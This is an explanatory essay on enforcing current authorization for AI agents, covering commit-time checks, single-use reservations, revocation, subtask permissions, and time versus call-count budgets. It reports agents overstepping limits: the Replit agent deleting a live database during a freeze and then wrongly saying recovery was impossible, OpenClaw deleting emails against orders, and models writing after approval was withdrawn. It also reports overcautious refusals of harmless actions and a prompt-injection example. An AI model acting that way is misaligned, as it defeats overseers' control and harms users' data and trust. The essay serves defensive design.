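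An epoch shows that authority is current but not what the authority covers. In one test, Santos-Grueiro issued approvals that named only an epoch, and the services accepted an approval for one action as permission for another. After he included the whole action in each signed approval, which took 30 lines of code, the services refused all six such requests. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related gap, in which an agent keeps its general permission to use an operation after the decision to use it in a particular case has become invalid.

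### Five conditions for one action

Santos-Grueiro calls his rule commit-time authorization. A service may make a change only if one complete and current justification supports it at the commit point. A justification can have five parts, shown here for the release agent.

| Part | What must be true at 09:30 |
|---|---|
| Live grant | The manager's approval still stands. |
| Current premises | The facts the manager relied on, such as the specification of version 7, haven't changed. |
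| Completed dependencies | The tests that had to finish first have finished. |
| Exact match | The approval covers this version on these servers. |
| Permitted path | Nobody has cancelled the run that sent the request. |

The release agent's request meets every requirement except a live grant. A company's policy lists the requirements for each kind of action, which must always include a live grant and an exact match.

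CommitGate, the program Santos-Grueiro wrote to apply the rule, checks the available justifications before the request goes out and picks a complete one. The service that makes the change then repeats the check in the same indivisible step as the change. The early check avoids pointless requests and can report which part of a justification is missing. But an approver can still withdraw approval after it, so only the check inside the service closes the check-to-use gap.

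He also used the proof-checking software Lean to prove that no change in his model takes effect without a complete justification. The proof assumes that every protected change goes through the checking service and that the check and the change happen as a single step. It doesn't show that the company chose the right policy, and if the policy leaves out a condition that matters, the service can follow it exactly and still make a forbidden change.

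### Why approvals can't be combined

The five parts have to come from the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to change a ticket that is now at version 8, and it has two approvals for the change:

- Approval 3 still stands, but it applies to the ticket at version 7.
- Approval 4 applies to version 8, but its approver has withdrawn it.

Neither approval authorizes the change. A program that checked each condition separately could still let it through by combining the live grant from approval 3 with the current premise from approval 4, which Santos-Grueiro calls pooling. Both pieces of evidence would be genuine and up to date, but the first approver never agreed to change version 8, and the second no longer agrees to it.

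CommitGate prevents pooling by requiring every signed piece of evidence to name the justification it belongs to and refusing any set of evidence that names more than one. Removing this check from one test system let the pooled request through, and seven lines of code were enough to block it again. The check doesn't block legitimate alternatives. If approval 4 were still valid, its own evidence would authorize the change regardless of what had happened to approval 3.

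This protection depends on issuers being honest and never reusing a name. It also addresses pooling, a danger that nobody has yet reported in a real product. Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in cases he constructed, and in none of the 17 product flaws he collected.

### When another service holds the approval

A service can check an approval and make a change in one step if it stores both. The deployment service doesn't store the manager's approval, so it would have to ask the approval system and then install version 7. The manager could withdraw the approval after the approval system replies but before the service installs version 7.

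Santos-Grueiro handles this with a single-use reservation. When the agent is ready to act, the approval system checks the justification and issues a signed record that names the approval, the exact change, the version of the resource, an expiry time and a random identifier. The deployment service then verifies the record, makes the change and marks the identifier as used in one transaction. It rejects any second request with the same identifier.

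A reservation is in effect a very short lease, so it can remain valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn. In one test, the approval system issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock that expired at tick 12. The approver withdrew approval at tick 11. The service would still accept the reservation at tick 12 but refused it at tick 13. If a reservation lasts for time *τ* and each clock is within *ε* of a common time, the change can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation was issued. For a one-second reservation and clocks within five milliseconds of the common time, the limit is 1.01 seconds.

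In the release example, the deployment came ten minutes after the withdrawal, so a limit of about a second would be a large improvement. A shorter reservation reduces the delay further, though under heavy load it may expire before the agent can use it. If a withdrawal has to take effect at once, the approval system must be able to revoke reservations, or the two services must commit together.

### Outside providers and lost replies

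A company can build this check into its own deployment service but not into a payment company's systems. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) adapted the check to outside providers in *AID-Guard* and tested it with Stripe, which processes payments, and Resend, which sends email. AID-Guard holds the credentials for the provider. Just before it submits a request, it checks that the request is exactly the one the user approved and that the approval still stands. If the approval depends on the state of something at the provider, the provider must also confirm that the state hasn't changed.

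With providers like these, AID-Guard can't combine the check and the change in a single step, so it combines the check with a permanent record of the submission instead. AID-Guard refuses to submit if the user withdraws before that record exists, but the request may still take effect if the user withdraws afterwards.

A lost reply can also lead an agent to act twice on one approval. Suppose the user approves one reimbursement email and the provider sends it, but the provider's reply never arrives. If the agent tries again, it could send the email twice. AID-Guard treats the approval as used until the outcome is known. It allows a replacement only once it has proof that the original request had no effect and can no longer have one.

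All 210 trials with Stripe turned out as Tong and colleagues had predicted, and another 80 tests of replacements, cancellations and crashes across the two providers produced no duplicates. But the strictest setting lowered agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. In a separate comparison, a more flexible setting allowed nine or ten more legitimate completions than the strict one, and the researchers observed no unsafe effects with either.

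### An earlier check against a check inside the change

A test of a strict check is unlikely to show it failing. In *ResidualAuth* (2026), all eight of the agents' unauthorized attempts took effect when the authorization check was only advisory. None of another eight took effect when a gate executed only authorized requests, but that result follows from the gate's definition. Santos-Grueiro says the same of his own protected runs, because the service and its scoring program applied the same rule. His experiments are more informative about which weaker checks fail, how much legitimate work a strict check blocks, how long the check takes, and whether an agent can find a permitted alternative after a refusal.

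To compare the checks, the experiment stored approvals in one service and tickets in another. A model prepared a change to a ticket that was at version 7. The test program then changed the approval but not the ticket.

| What happened to the approval | No check | Ticket version checked | Approval rechecked before the write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
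| Withdrawn before the recheck | Changed | Changed | Refused | Refused |
| Withdrawn after the recheck | Changed | Changed | Changed | Refused |
| Withdrawn, but another approval was current | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |

Rechecking the approval caught withdrawals made before the check but missed those made just after it. Node A's check of its lock had the same gap. Each result was the same in all 15 runs, but the repetition adds little because the models had only copied out a prepared action before the approval changed. All the withdrawals also came before the approval system issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested a withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime only with the simulated clock.

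In another test, three services each stored their own approvals. He tried 12 unauthorized changes, some with forged or incomplete evidence. Checking the resource one last time before the write stopped only three. A full check inside the service stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorized changes, with or without CommitGate in front of it. If a company's service can perform the full check, that check provides the safety, and CommitGate mainly adds clearer error reports.

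### LangChain and OpenHands

Widely used agent software often has no such check. LangChain, whose framework many programmers use to build agents, explains in its documentation that a run can save its state, pause for a person's decision, and carry out the approved action later with its original arguments. Santos-Grueiro found that the framework doesn't look at the approval policy or the ticket again when it resumes. (OpenAI's Agents SDK does look up its decision at that point and ties it to the exact arguments, which covers part of the rule.)

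The ticket or its approval was changed during the pause in 23 runs. LangChain made all 28 writes that were waiting for approval, though none had current authority. With CommitGate attached, it made none of them. The model couldn't have prevented these writes, because LangChain gives it no turn between the pause and the write.

Five models then worked on ticket tasks with the check in place and chose their own tools. They attempted 131 writes. The system allowed all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. Sixteen of the refusals protected nobody. They occurred because the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so an edit to a part the agent hadn't read made the approval invalid. Approvals that name only the relevant facts can avoid this. In a separate test of nine harmless changes, these approvals let every authorized action through, while approvals tied to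 a counter for the whole service blocked all nine.

One failure occurred without outside interference. All five models sent two writes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write created version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied, but LangChain made both writes anyway. With the check, the service refused the second write each time. Three models then obtained a new approval, and two never completed the write.

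The tests with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, most resemble the release example. The agent fixed an old bug in a Python library, tested the fix and published it through a release service. That service held separate approvals for production and for staging, where a company tries out software before release. The agent's instructions were to publish to staging if it lost its approval for production.

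With GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, when the service checked only the state of the code, it published to production in all 12 runs where the approval had ended. The code passed its tests every time, so the tests gave no sign of the problem. When the service also checked the approval, it published in all 12 runs where the approval was current and in none of the 12 where the owner had silently withdrawn it. In 11 of the 12 runs with a withdrawn approval, the agent then published to staging, and in the other it stopped. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, seldom got as far as publishing, even with a valid approval.

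Agents recovered less reliably when they had to work out the next step themselves. In another study, each model faced 42 cases in which a change had invalidated its request but a permitted route remained, such as renewing an outdated premise. GPT completed 30 of them while authorized, Fable 29, Gemma 27, Sonnet 16 and Qwen 9. Anthropic's API rejected Fable's other 13 cases. Without the check, the same models mostly made unauthorized changes when nobody told them that anything had changed.

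The check takes little time. CommitGate's first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer, on average, than a simpler program applying the same policy. That difference doesn't include most of the time and work that reservations would add to a system without them. The whole sequence of check, reservation and write typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, though any write would need part of that time. Programmers also have to connect each protected action to the check, which took 187 lines of code for LangChain.

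### Attacks outside the policy

A service can enforce only the conditions in its policy, so a fairer test uses attacks that someone else designed. *CONTINUITY* (2026) provides 2,560 such attacks, written to test its own system for protecting agents. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, used them on a similar design that also checks authority at the moment of action. In Shu's own tests, the design had blocked all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Against the outside attacks, it stopped those that broke a condition in its policy but let through 25 percent, which broke other rules, including rules about where data had come from.

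Shu also rebuilt an earlier version of Santos-Grueiro's design, and the rebuilt version let through 44.5 percent of the attacks. Santos-Grueiro replied that it used a different policy and service from his, and that the attacks covered additional rules about the origin and transformation of data. His objection is reasonable, but it also means his own perfect scores depend on the attacks he chose.

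*CONTINUITY* shows that a system can check an action against an exact permit and still let the wrong action through. Suppose a gateway approves a payment, and another program converts the request into the provider's format but changes the recipient. If the permit issuer never compares the result with what the gateway approved, it will issue a permit for the altered payment, and the provider will carry it out because it matches the permit. A system with a gateway and an exact permit, but no comparison between them, let through 65.6 percent of the test attacks. The full CONTINUITY system stopped them all, although its designers had written the attacks.

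### Permissions that end with a subtask

A check at the moment of action catches a withdrawn permission, but somebody has to withdraw it first, and people rarely do this for small permissions within a task. A coding agent may need a file for ten minutes but keep access to it all afternoon. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws permissions automatically.

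His example is an agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file, `src/api.py`, and carry it through to another, `src/serialization.py`.

| Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts. | It gives the agent access to the API file, its tests and the test command. |
| The agent tries to read some packaging notes. | It refuses, because the task's rules don't allow this at any stage. |
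| The agent asks for access to the serialization file. | It issues handles for the file, since the rules allow access on request. |
| The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file. | It allows both. |
| The tests pass. | It withdraws the handles. |
| The agent tries an old handle again. | It refuses. |

A handle is a reference that PORTICO looks up in its own records. Each one is valid for a single task, epoch, resource and kind of action. The file's name stays in the agent's conversation after the subtask closes, but the name alone gives no access. The agent also can't keep a permission open by saying it is still working, because PORTICO acts on the results of tests it runs itself, or on a signal from a person or the software managing the task.

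To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same points but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs. In each run, the agent tried to read a file again after its subtask had closed. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten.

Ten runs is a very small test, and the result follows from PORTICO's rules. It shows that the withdrawal worked and didn't prevent the agent from finishing these tasks, but not how often agents would reuse old permissions in ordinary work. Further tests of six cases each extended the comparison to changing files, altering Git repositories and sending data over the network. In each test, the version without withdrawal allowed all six forbidden actions, and PORTICO allowed none.

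PORTICO had a clearer drawback in larger tests. On one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. With the fixed list, though, they went outside the task's limits in about 8 percent of runs. On tasks in real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for new ones. Someone also has to write the rules for each task, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes.

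The tests ran one request at a time. If an agent sends several at once, PORTICO would have to check each handle again immediately before the action. Otherwise, a request it had already allowed could take effect after the subtask closed.

### Plans based on old information

An agent can have current permission and current information and still follow an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes an agent that writes a shipping plan from a customer's order. The customer cancels and the order record changes, but nobody rewrites the plan. Another agent then retrieves the latest version of both, follows the plan and ships the goods. A check that each record is the newest version would find nothing wrong.

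Their system, PlanFence, stores with each plan the exact versions of the records behind it. Before the agent ships anything, PlanFence checks the order's current version with its owner. The plan was based on version 3 and the order is now at version 4, so PlanFence has the agent make a new plan and checks again. If the order has changed again, PlanFence blocks the action. This is a way to test what Santos-Grueiro calls current premises when one agent plans and another acts.

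In 30 live workflows, the researchers changed one requirement after the planning stage. Agents with PlanFence completed all 30 correctly. Agents that only fetched the latest requirement acted on the old plan in all 30, but the test put them at a disadvantage because they fetched it after choosing their action. When the acting agent fetched the requirement before choosing, it chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. None of those tasks succeeded, because a later agent was still using the old requirement and undid the work. PlanFence also passed the checked information to that later agent.

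On a simulated mobile network, PlanFence, which checks records at the moment of action, delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, however often the records changed. Telling every agent about every change delayed actions by 52 milliseconds when changes were rare and by 1,196 milliseconds when they were frequent. PlanFence was therefore faster when records changed more often than agents acted on them.

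PlanFence has a check-to-use gap of its own because a record can change after its owner replies and before the agent acts. This happened once in the live tests. The application also has to list the records that matter. Chen and colleagues say the check doesn't establish that an action is authorized. In the release example, PlanFence would have let the deployment go ahead unless a programmer had listed the manager's approval among the records behind the plan.

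## Does an agent notice that its authority has ended?

A service that checks authority before every change doesn't rely on the agent to know whether its permission still stands. That was right for node A, which couldn't check anything while it was frozen. But an agent can read a message about a withdrawn approval, ask whether the approval still stands, and stop. If agents did this reliably, companies might not need to build a check into every service.

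### The case for relying on the agent

Stronger models seem better at noticing that their authority has ended. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) includes tasks in which one command opens a window of ten steps, and the server resets if the agent hasn't finished by then. Weaker models kept trying to use session data that the reset had erased. Frontier models inferred that the window had expired, went back to the first step and opened a new one.

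Noticing that authority has ended also has practical benefits. If an outside service, such as an email provider, doesn't check whether the agent still has authority, and no gate in front of the service does either, the agent's judgment is the only safeguard. An agent that learns early that its authority has been withdrawn can also look for a permitted alternative instead of preparing work that a service will refuse.

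The reset left evidence, though, because the agent's session data stopped working. The manager's withdrawal in the release example left no such evidence.

### Eighteen tasks with a change partway through

Santos-Grueiro tested this by giving five models 18 tasks that each required a lasting change on a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. After the agent's first preparation step or write, the test program withdrew the approval, cancelled the run or changed a fact that the approval depended on. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, received a factual notice with the result of its preparation step, or had a status tool available throughout.

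The table covers runs on services that didn't check authority, so only the agent could prevent an unauthorized change. The middle three columns count runs in which the agent completed its task by making an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Asked for status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
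| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Notices almost eliminated unauthorized completions for the three larger models. To confirm that the notice made the difference, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice arrived before any write. Unauthorized completions fell from 17 to none in GPT's 20 pairs, and from 29 to none in Sonnet's 34. Notices also helped agents complete tasks with valid authority. GPT did so in 11 tasks after a notice, compared with 3 when it got no signal.

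Qwen did worse partly because, in 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, it sent the write together with the preparation step, before a notice could reach it.

In 22 of each model's 36 silent runs, the test program had changed the approval itself or the status of the run, and none of the agent's tools could reveal that. The agent could have avoided the error only by leaving the task unfinished, so the high numbers in the "no signal" column don't all reflect carelessness. The other 14 runs are a fairer test because the agent could have discovered the change by rereading a record before it wrote. GPT still made an unauthorized change in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 for which there are answers.

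Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study. It classed them as cybersecurity requests, a category that also covers harmless security work. The refusals mostly had nothing to do with authority, since they were about as common in runs where nothing changed, and 65 came at the first request. But the API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs aren't a representative sample.

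### Agents that could have asked

GPT used the status tool in almost every run and made only two unauthorized completions. The other models used it in half their runs or fewer, and their results improved much less. Using the tool didn't always help. Fable used it in 13 of its 27 answered runs and made unauthorized completions in 17, so at least three runs included both. In those runs, it may have used the tool only after writing.

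GPT was less careful in the OpenHands coding tests. The release instructions named a status command for the models to use. When the owner silently withdrew production approval, neither GPT nor the two Claude models ran that command before first trying to publish. When the withdrawal was visible, the three models published to staging instead in all 12 runs.

To notice that an approval has expired, an agent has to consider how much time has passed. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) compared models' decisions with human judgments on whether an agent should look something up again after a delay or rely on what it already had. Without timestamps, the models scored close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. With a timestamp on every message, the best model still scored below 65 percent. These models are more than a year old, and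 the questions were about outdated information, not permissions. Cheng and colleagues also found that further training could improve the results.

### Full credit for unauthorized changes

A benchmark that scores only the finished task can reward an agent for acting without authority. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks (changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order) from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Khan also used. He added a permission to act on the customer's account, stored it outside the shop's database, and withdrew it just before the agent made its first change.

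GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma each made the change in all three runs, and the benchmark gave every run full credit because its scorer checks only the database. The permission was withdrawn so late that the agents had almost no chance to notice. In another version, the agents learned of the withdrawal when they asked for status, and all four models left the account alone every time, but the benchmark scored those runs as failures. A developer who chose models by this score would favour those that act on withdrawn permission.

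### Refusing when nothing is wrong

An agent can also avoid unauthorized changes by refusing to act. In a more controlled study, Santos-Grueiro gave the models 54 synthetic tasks, each in a harmless version and in four versions where something had invalidated the action. The model saw the result of an automatic validity check and had to commit or abort without checking again.

| Model | Committed despite a warning | Committed when nothing was wrong |
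|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

Qwen ignored nearly every warning. GPT refused all 54 harmless actions, explaining that it needed a recheck, which the study didn't allow. In the 18-task study, where it could reread the records, it completed all 72 runs in which nothing had changed. Its caution therefore blocked harmless actions only when it couldn't recheck. The test also named the option to go ahead "safe_commit", which may have affected the answers.

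### The Replit and OpenClaw deletions

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted a live database. The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for the business-software industry, and held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says it had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. It then said that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr got its data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by NDTV and wrote that it "should never be possible".

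The agent ignored a freeze that was still in force and that it had been told about repeatedly, so this was not a case of a permission expiring without the agent's knowledge. The agent also had direct access to the live data, and SaaStr found that Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. In response, Replit separated development databases from live ones and restricted the agent to the development side by default, which protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

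The OpenClaw case is less clear. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to free up space in the context window. She believed the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

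Yue had never given the agent this permission, so it couldn't have expired. She sent messages from her phone for three minutes, including "Stop don't do anything", but the agent kept going and she had to run to her computer to stop it. It's unclear from her posts whether those messages reached the model while it was working. If the software held them until the run ended, they couldn't have stopped the agent.

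Yue's explanation may be incomplete. She had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive but thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent later told her that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but a model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence.

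### Instructions lost in a summary

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the inbox case 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the user's instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions, so losing the instruction explains many of the deletions but not all of them.

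Other models show the same pattern. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on requests that would break a rule given earlier in the conversation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. No model broke a rule that was still in view, but after one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 percent of runs. The summaries were deliberately short, which made them more likely to omit the rule. Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software kept intact instead of summarizing.

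Summaries tend to keep the goal and lose the limits on how to pursue it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted nearly all three. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of users' requests for features but 37 percent of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature request from the files it has already written, but a restriction may exist only in the conversation.

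In these experiments the restriction remained in force, but the agent lost its record of it. A notice of withdrawal is also text in the conversation, so a summary could omit it too. The release agent might keep the goal of deploying version 7 and forget that the manager had withdrawn approval. None of the three studies tested this directly, but it would be safer to keep such notices outside the part of the conversation that the software summarizes.

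### Withdrawals that come too late for a notice

Neither the Replit nor the OpenClaw deletion involved a valid permission that later ended. Two flaws listed by Santos-Grueiro come closer, though they are documented software faults, not reports of actual harm. In OpenClaw, an approved action could wait in a queue while an operator tightened the policy, and then run anyway. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action to the machine that will run it, which is still before the action takes effect. The other flaw, which didn't involve an AI agent, was in Jenkins, a widely used tool for building and testing software. It let users rerun a job with a script whose approval had been revoked.

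A notice to the agent could have stopped the queued OpenClaw action only if the agent could still cancel it. Agents built on better models may check status more often and keep more restrictions in their summaries, which could make notices more effective. Notices are already worth sending, especially when an outside service won't check authority itself. But if the manager withdraws approval after the agent has sent its last request, only the deployment service can refuse that request.

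## Should authority be limited by time or by number of actions?

If a withdrawal reaches neither the agent nor the service that carries out its requests, the agent can keep acting until its permission runs out. With a lease, the damage depends on how fast the agent works. Suppose an issuer grants a permission for 60 seconds and withdraws it a moment later. A person who makes one request a second can still make about 60 requests, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make about 6,000.

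In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) argued that a fast agent's permission should end after a set number of actions. Parakhin is a data engineer at Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025), had already proposed credentials with a limited number of uses. Parakhin added a formal comparison with the alternatives.

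### Four limits on the damage

Suppose the issuer withdraws a permission while the agent is working at a steady speed. There are four ways the agent might come to stop:

- **Immediate notice.** The issuer sends the agent a message. The agent keeps working until it arrives, so the limit is its speed times the delay.
- **Checking at intervals.** The agent regularly asks whether its permission still stands. At worst, it asked just before the withdrawal. It then works for a full interval before asking again, and continues while the answer travels back.
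- **A lease.** At worst, the issuer withdraws the permission just after granting it, and the agent works for the whole term.
- **A budget.** The permission covers *n* actions. If the agent has used *k* of them, it has *n* − *k* left. It must then ask the issuer for more, and the issuer refuses. The agent can never take more than *n* actions after the withdrawal, however fast it works.

The table applies the settings of Parakhin's main example, with each step of the simulated clock taken as one second.

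| Method | Most calls after a withdrawal | At 100 calls a second | At one call a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that arrives after 5 seconds | speed × delay | 500 | 5 |
| Check every 23 seconds, with the same delay | speed × (interval + delay) | 2,800 | 28 |
| 60-second lease | speed × term | 6,000 | 60 |
| Budget of 50 calls | budget | 50 | 50 |

The limits for notices and checks hold only if messages get through. If the network loses a notice, the agent carries on. An agent that checks at intervals will also carry on unless it is designed to stop when it gets no answer. Leases and budgets still apply when messages are lost.

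A budget is stricter than a lease only for agents that make calls faster than the budget divided by the lease's term. Here that rate is 50 calls in 60 seconds, or slightly less than one a second. An agent that makes one call every ten seconds could make six more calls under the lease but 50 more under the budget.

### What the simulation shows

Parakhin simulated three situations ten times with each method. In the main one, a sales agent made 100 calls per clock step. In every run, it made 500 unauthorized calls with immediate notice, 2,400 with checks, 6,000 with a lease and 50 with a budget. The 120-fold difference between the lease and the budget, which Parakhin presents as the central result, was built into the design, because the program gave the agent a constant speed and a counter that stopped it at 50. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how real agents behave.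 The 2,400 for checks is lower than the 2,800 in the table because Parakhin's calculation assumed a delay of one step, although the scenario specified five.

In a simulation of slow payment agents, the lease allowed slightly fewer unauthorized calls than the budget, with an average of 29.9 against 32.3. The withdrawal of authority came when the lease had only 20 of its 120 steps left.

In the last simulation, an agent suddenly sped up and monitoring software withdrew its permission. The agent made an average of 16 unauthorized calls under the budget and 2,951 under the lease, a 184-fold difference. This is weak evidence about leases, because Parakhin set the lease to last 3,000 steps and ran the simulation for only 300, so the lease could never expire. Checking permission every ten steps resulted in 10.8 unauthorized calls, fewer than either.

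### What a budget costs

An agent making 100 calls a second uses up a budget of 50 calls in half a second, so it has to contact the issuer 120 times as often as with a 60-second lease. A half-second lease would need the same number of renewals and would also limit the damage to 50 calls. If the agent's speed is constant and the issuer knows it, a budget has no advantage over a lease of the right length.

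The advantage of limiting the number of actions appears when the agent's speed is unknown or can change. A budget of 50 calls still allows only 50 if the agent becomes ten times faster. Very short leases may also be unavailable. According to *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), temporary credentials from AWS's token service last at least 900 seconds, which is enough for 90,000 calls at 100 a second.

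Parakhin estimates the overhead of a 50-call budget at 2 percent, because one call in 50 requires a renewal. The share of time lost could be higher. If an agent made 50 calls in half a second and then waited a tenth of a second for each renewal, it would spend a sixth of its time waiting. If the issuer went down, the agent would use up its budget and stop within half a second.

A limit on the number of actions has no end date, so a slow agent can keep its authority for too long. An agent that makes one call a night would take about seven weeks to use up a budget of 50 calls, and could still be acting on a permission that its owner withdrew in the first week.

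Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second shouldn't hold time-limited credentials. Keeping the time limit and adding a call limit would be safer, so that a permission ends after 50 calls or 60 seconds, whichever comes first. The fast agent would lose its access after 50 calls, and the nightly one within a minute.

### Keeping the count

In Parakhin's simulation, each agent keeps its own counter, which a compromised agent could ignore. A secure system would have to keep the count elsewhere, which is harder than enforcing an expiry time, because any service can compare a token's end time with its own clock. But if two services receive the same token with one call left, neither can tell whether the other has already accepted it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that during a partition, both sides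 can spend the same remaining unit of the budget. To keep both sides working safely, the issuer must give each its own share beforehand.

Action limits are also harder than time limits to pass on to helpers. An orchestrator whose permission ends at 15:00 can pass that end time to 50 helpers, and all of them will stop at 15:00. But if it gives each helper a copy of its 50-call budget, they can make 2,500 calls between them. Parakhin's proof covers each permission separately, so it doesn't rule this out. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the helpers' shares to add up to no more than the original budget. However, when an orchestrator divides a budget in advance, some helpers may run out while others have calls to spare.

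Moving unused shares between helpers is risky, as Zhu and Wang illustrate with an orchestrator that may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply is lost.
3. The orchestrator waits, assumes that A has failed, and gives A's share to B.
4. B makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through, making three.

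Waiting longer at step 3 wouldn't solve this, because a lost reply looks the same whether or not the payment happened. Zhu and Wang's system keeps A's share reserved until it has proof that the payment went through or can never go through. If it never gets that proof, nobody can use the share again.

Some budgets also count things that nobody can measure until a call has finished, such as money or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). In one test of *Agent Contracts*, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it.

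### When one action is enough

A budget limits how many actions an agent takes, not how much harm each one does. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could use its remaining calls for the most damaging actions available. Parakhin cites the Replit deletion as an example of the danger, though that agent violated a code freeze rather than acting after its permission had expired.

The choice of what to count also matters. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that rate, about 466 a second. At the alleged rate, a limit of 50 deleted files would have been reached in roughly a tenth of a second, while a limit of 50 commands might have made no difference, since one command can delete a whole folder.

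One remedy is to give agents a budget and deduct more for actions that are harder to undo. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) bases each deduction on the loss that would remain after every attempt to reverse the action, so a signed long-term contract uses more of the budget than a draft order. All of a company's agents share one budget. In the paper's example, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will accept $250,000 of exposure a day. Without the shared budget, the agents exceed the company's limit by a factor of 2.4, even though every order is within its agent's limit.

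*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes combining leases with a budget that refills over time. Stronger permissions get shorter leases, for example 60 minutes to read a code repository and 20 to change it. Every minute an agent holds a permission deducts from its budget, and repeated requests increase the amount deducted. The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not how many calls it makes with that access.

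In an illustration by Parkinson and colleagues, a malicious instruction makes an agent request access to one private repository after another. The agent obtains eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. When the budget runs out, it loses access to all eight, at least 42 minutes before their leases would have ended. A separate rule keeps the code from leaking by banning the agent from publishing anything after it has read private data. The researchers haven't tested the design with real agents. They also accept that an agent can disclose a secret in seconds, and recommend a separate approval for each use of a permission whose misuse can't be undone. But asking for approval every time could make people less careful. The researchers cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of requests, possibly because they had stopped reading them closely.

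### Permission for one action

An approval for a single action is meant to be used once, but an agent can still use it twice after a lost reply, as with the reimbursement email. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that tokens that work only once don't prevent this. Suppose a user approves a $500 transfer, which succeeds, but the confirmation is lost and the agent asks again. An issuer that records only which tokens have been used will refuse the old token but may create a new one for the same approval. The user then pays $1,000, even though each token worked only once.

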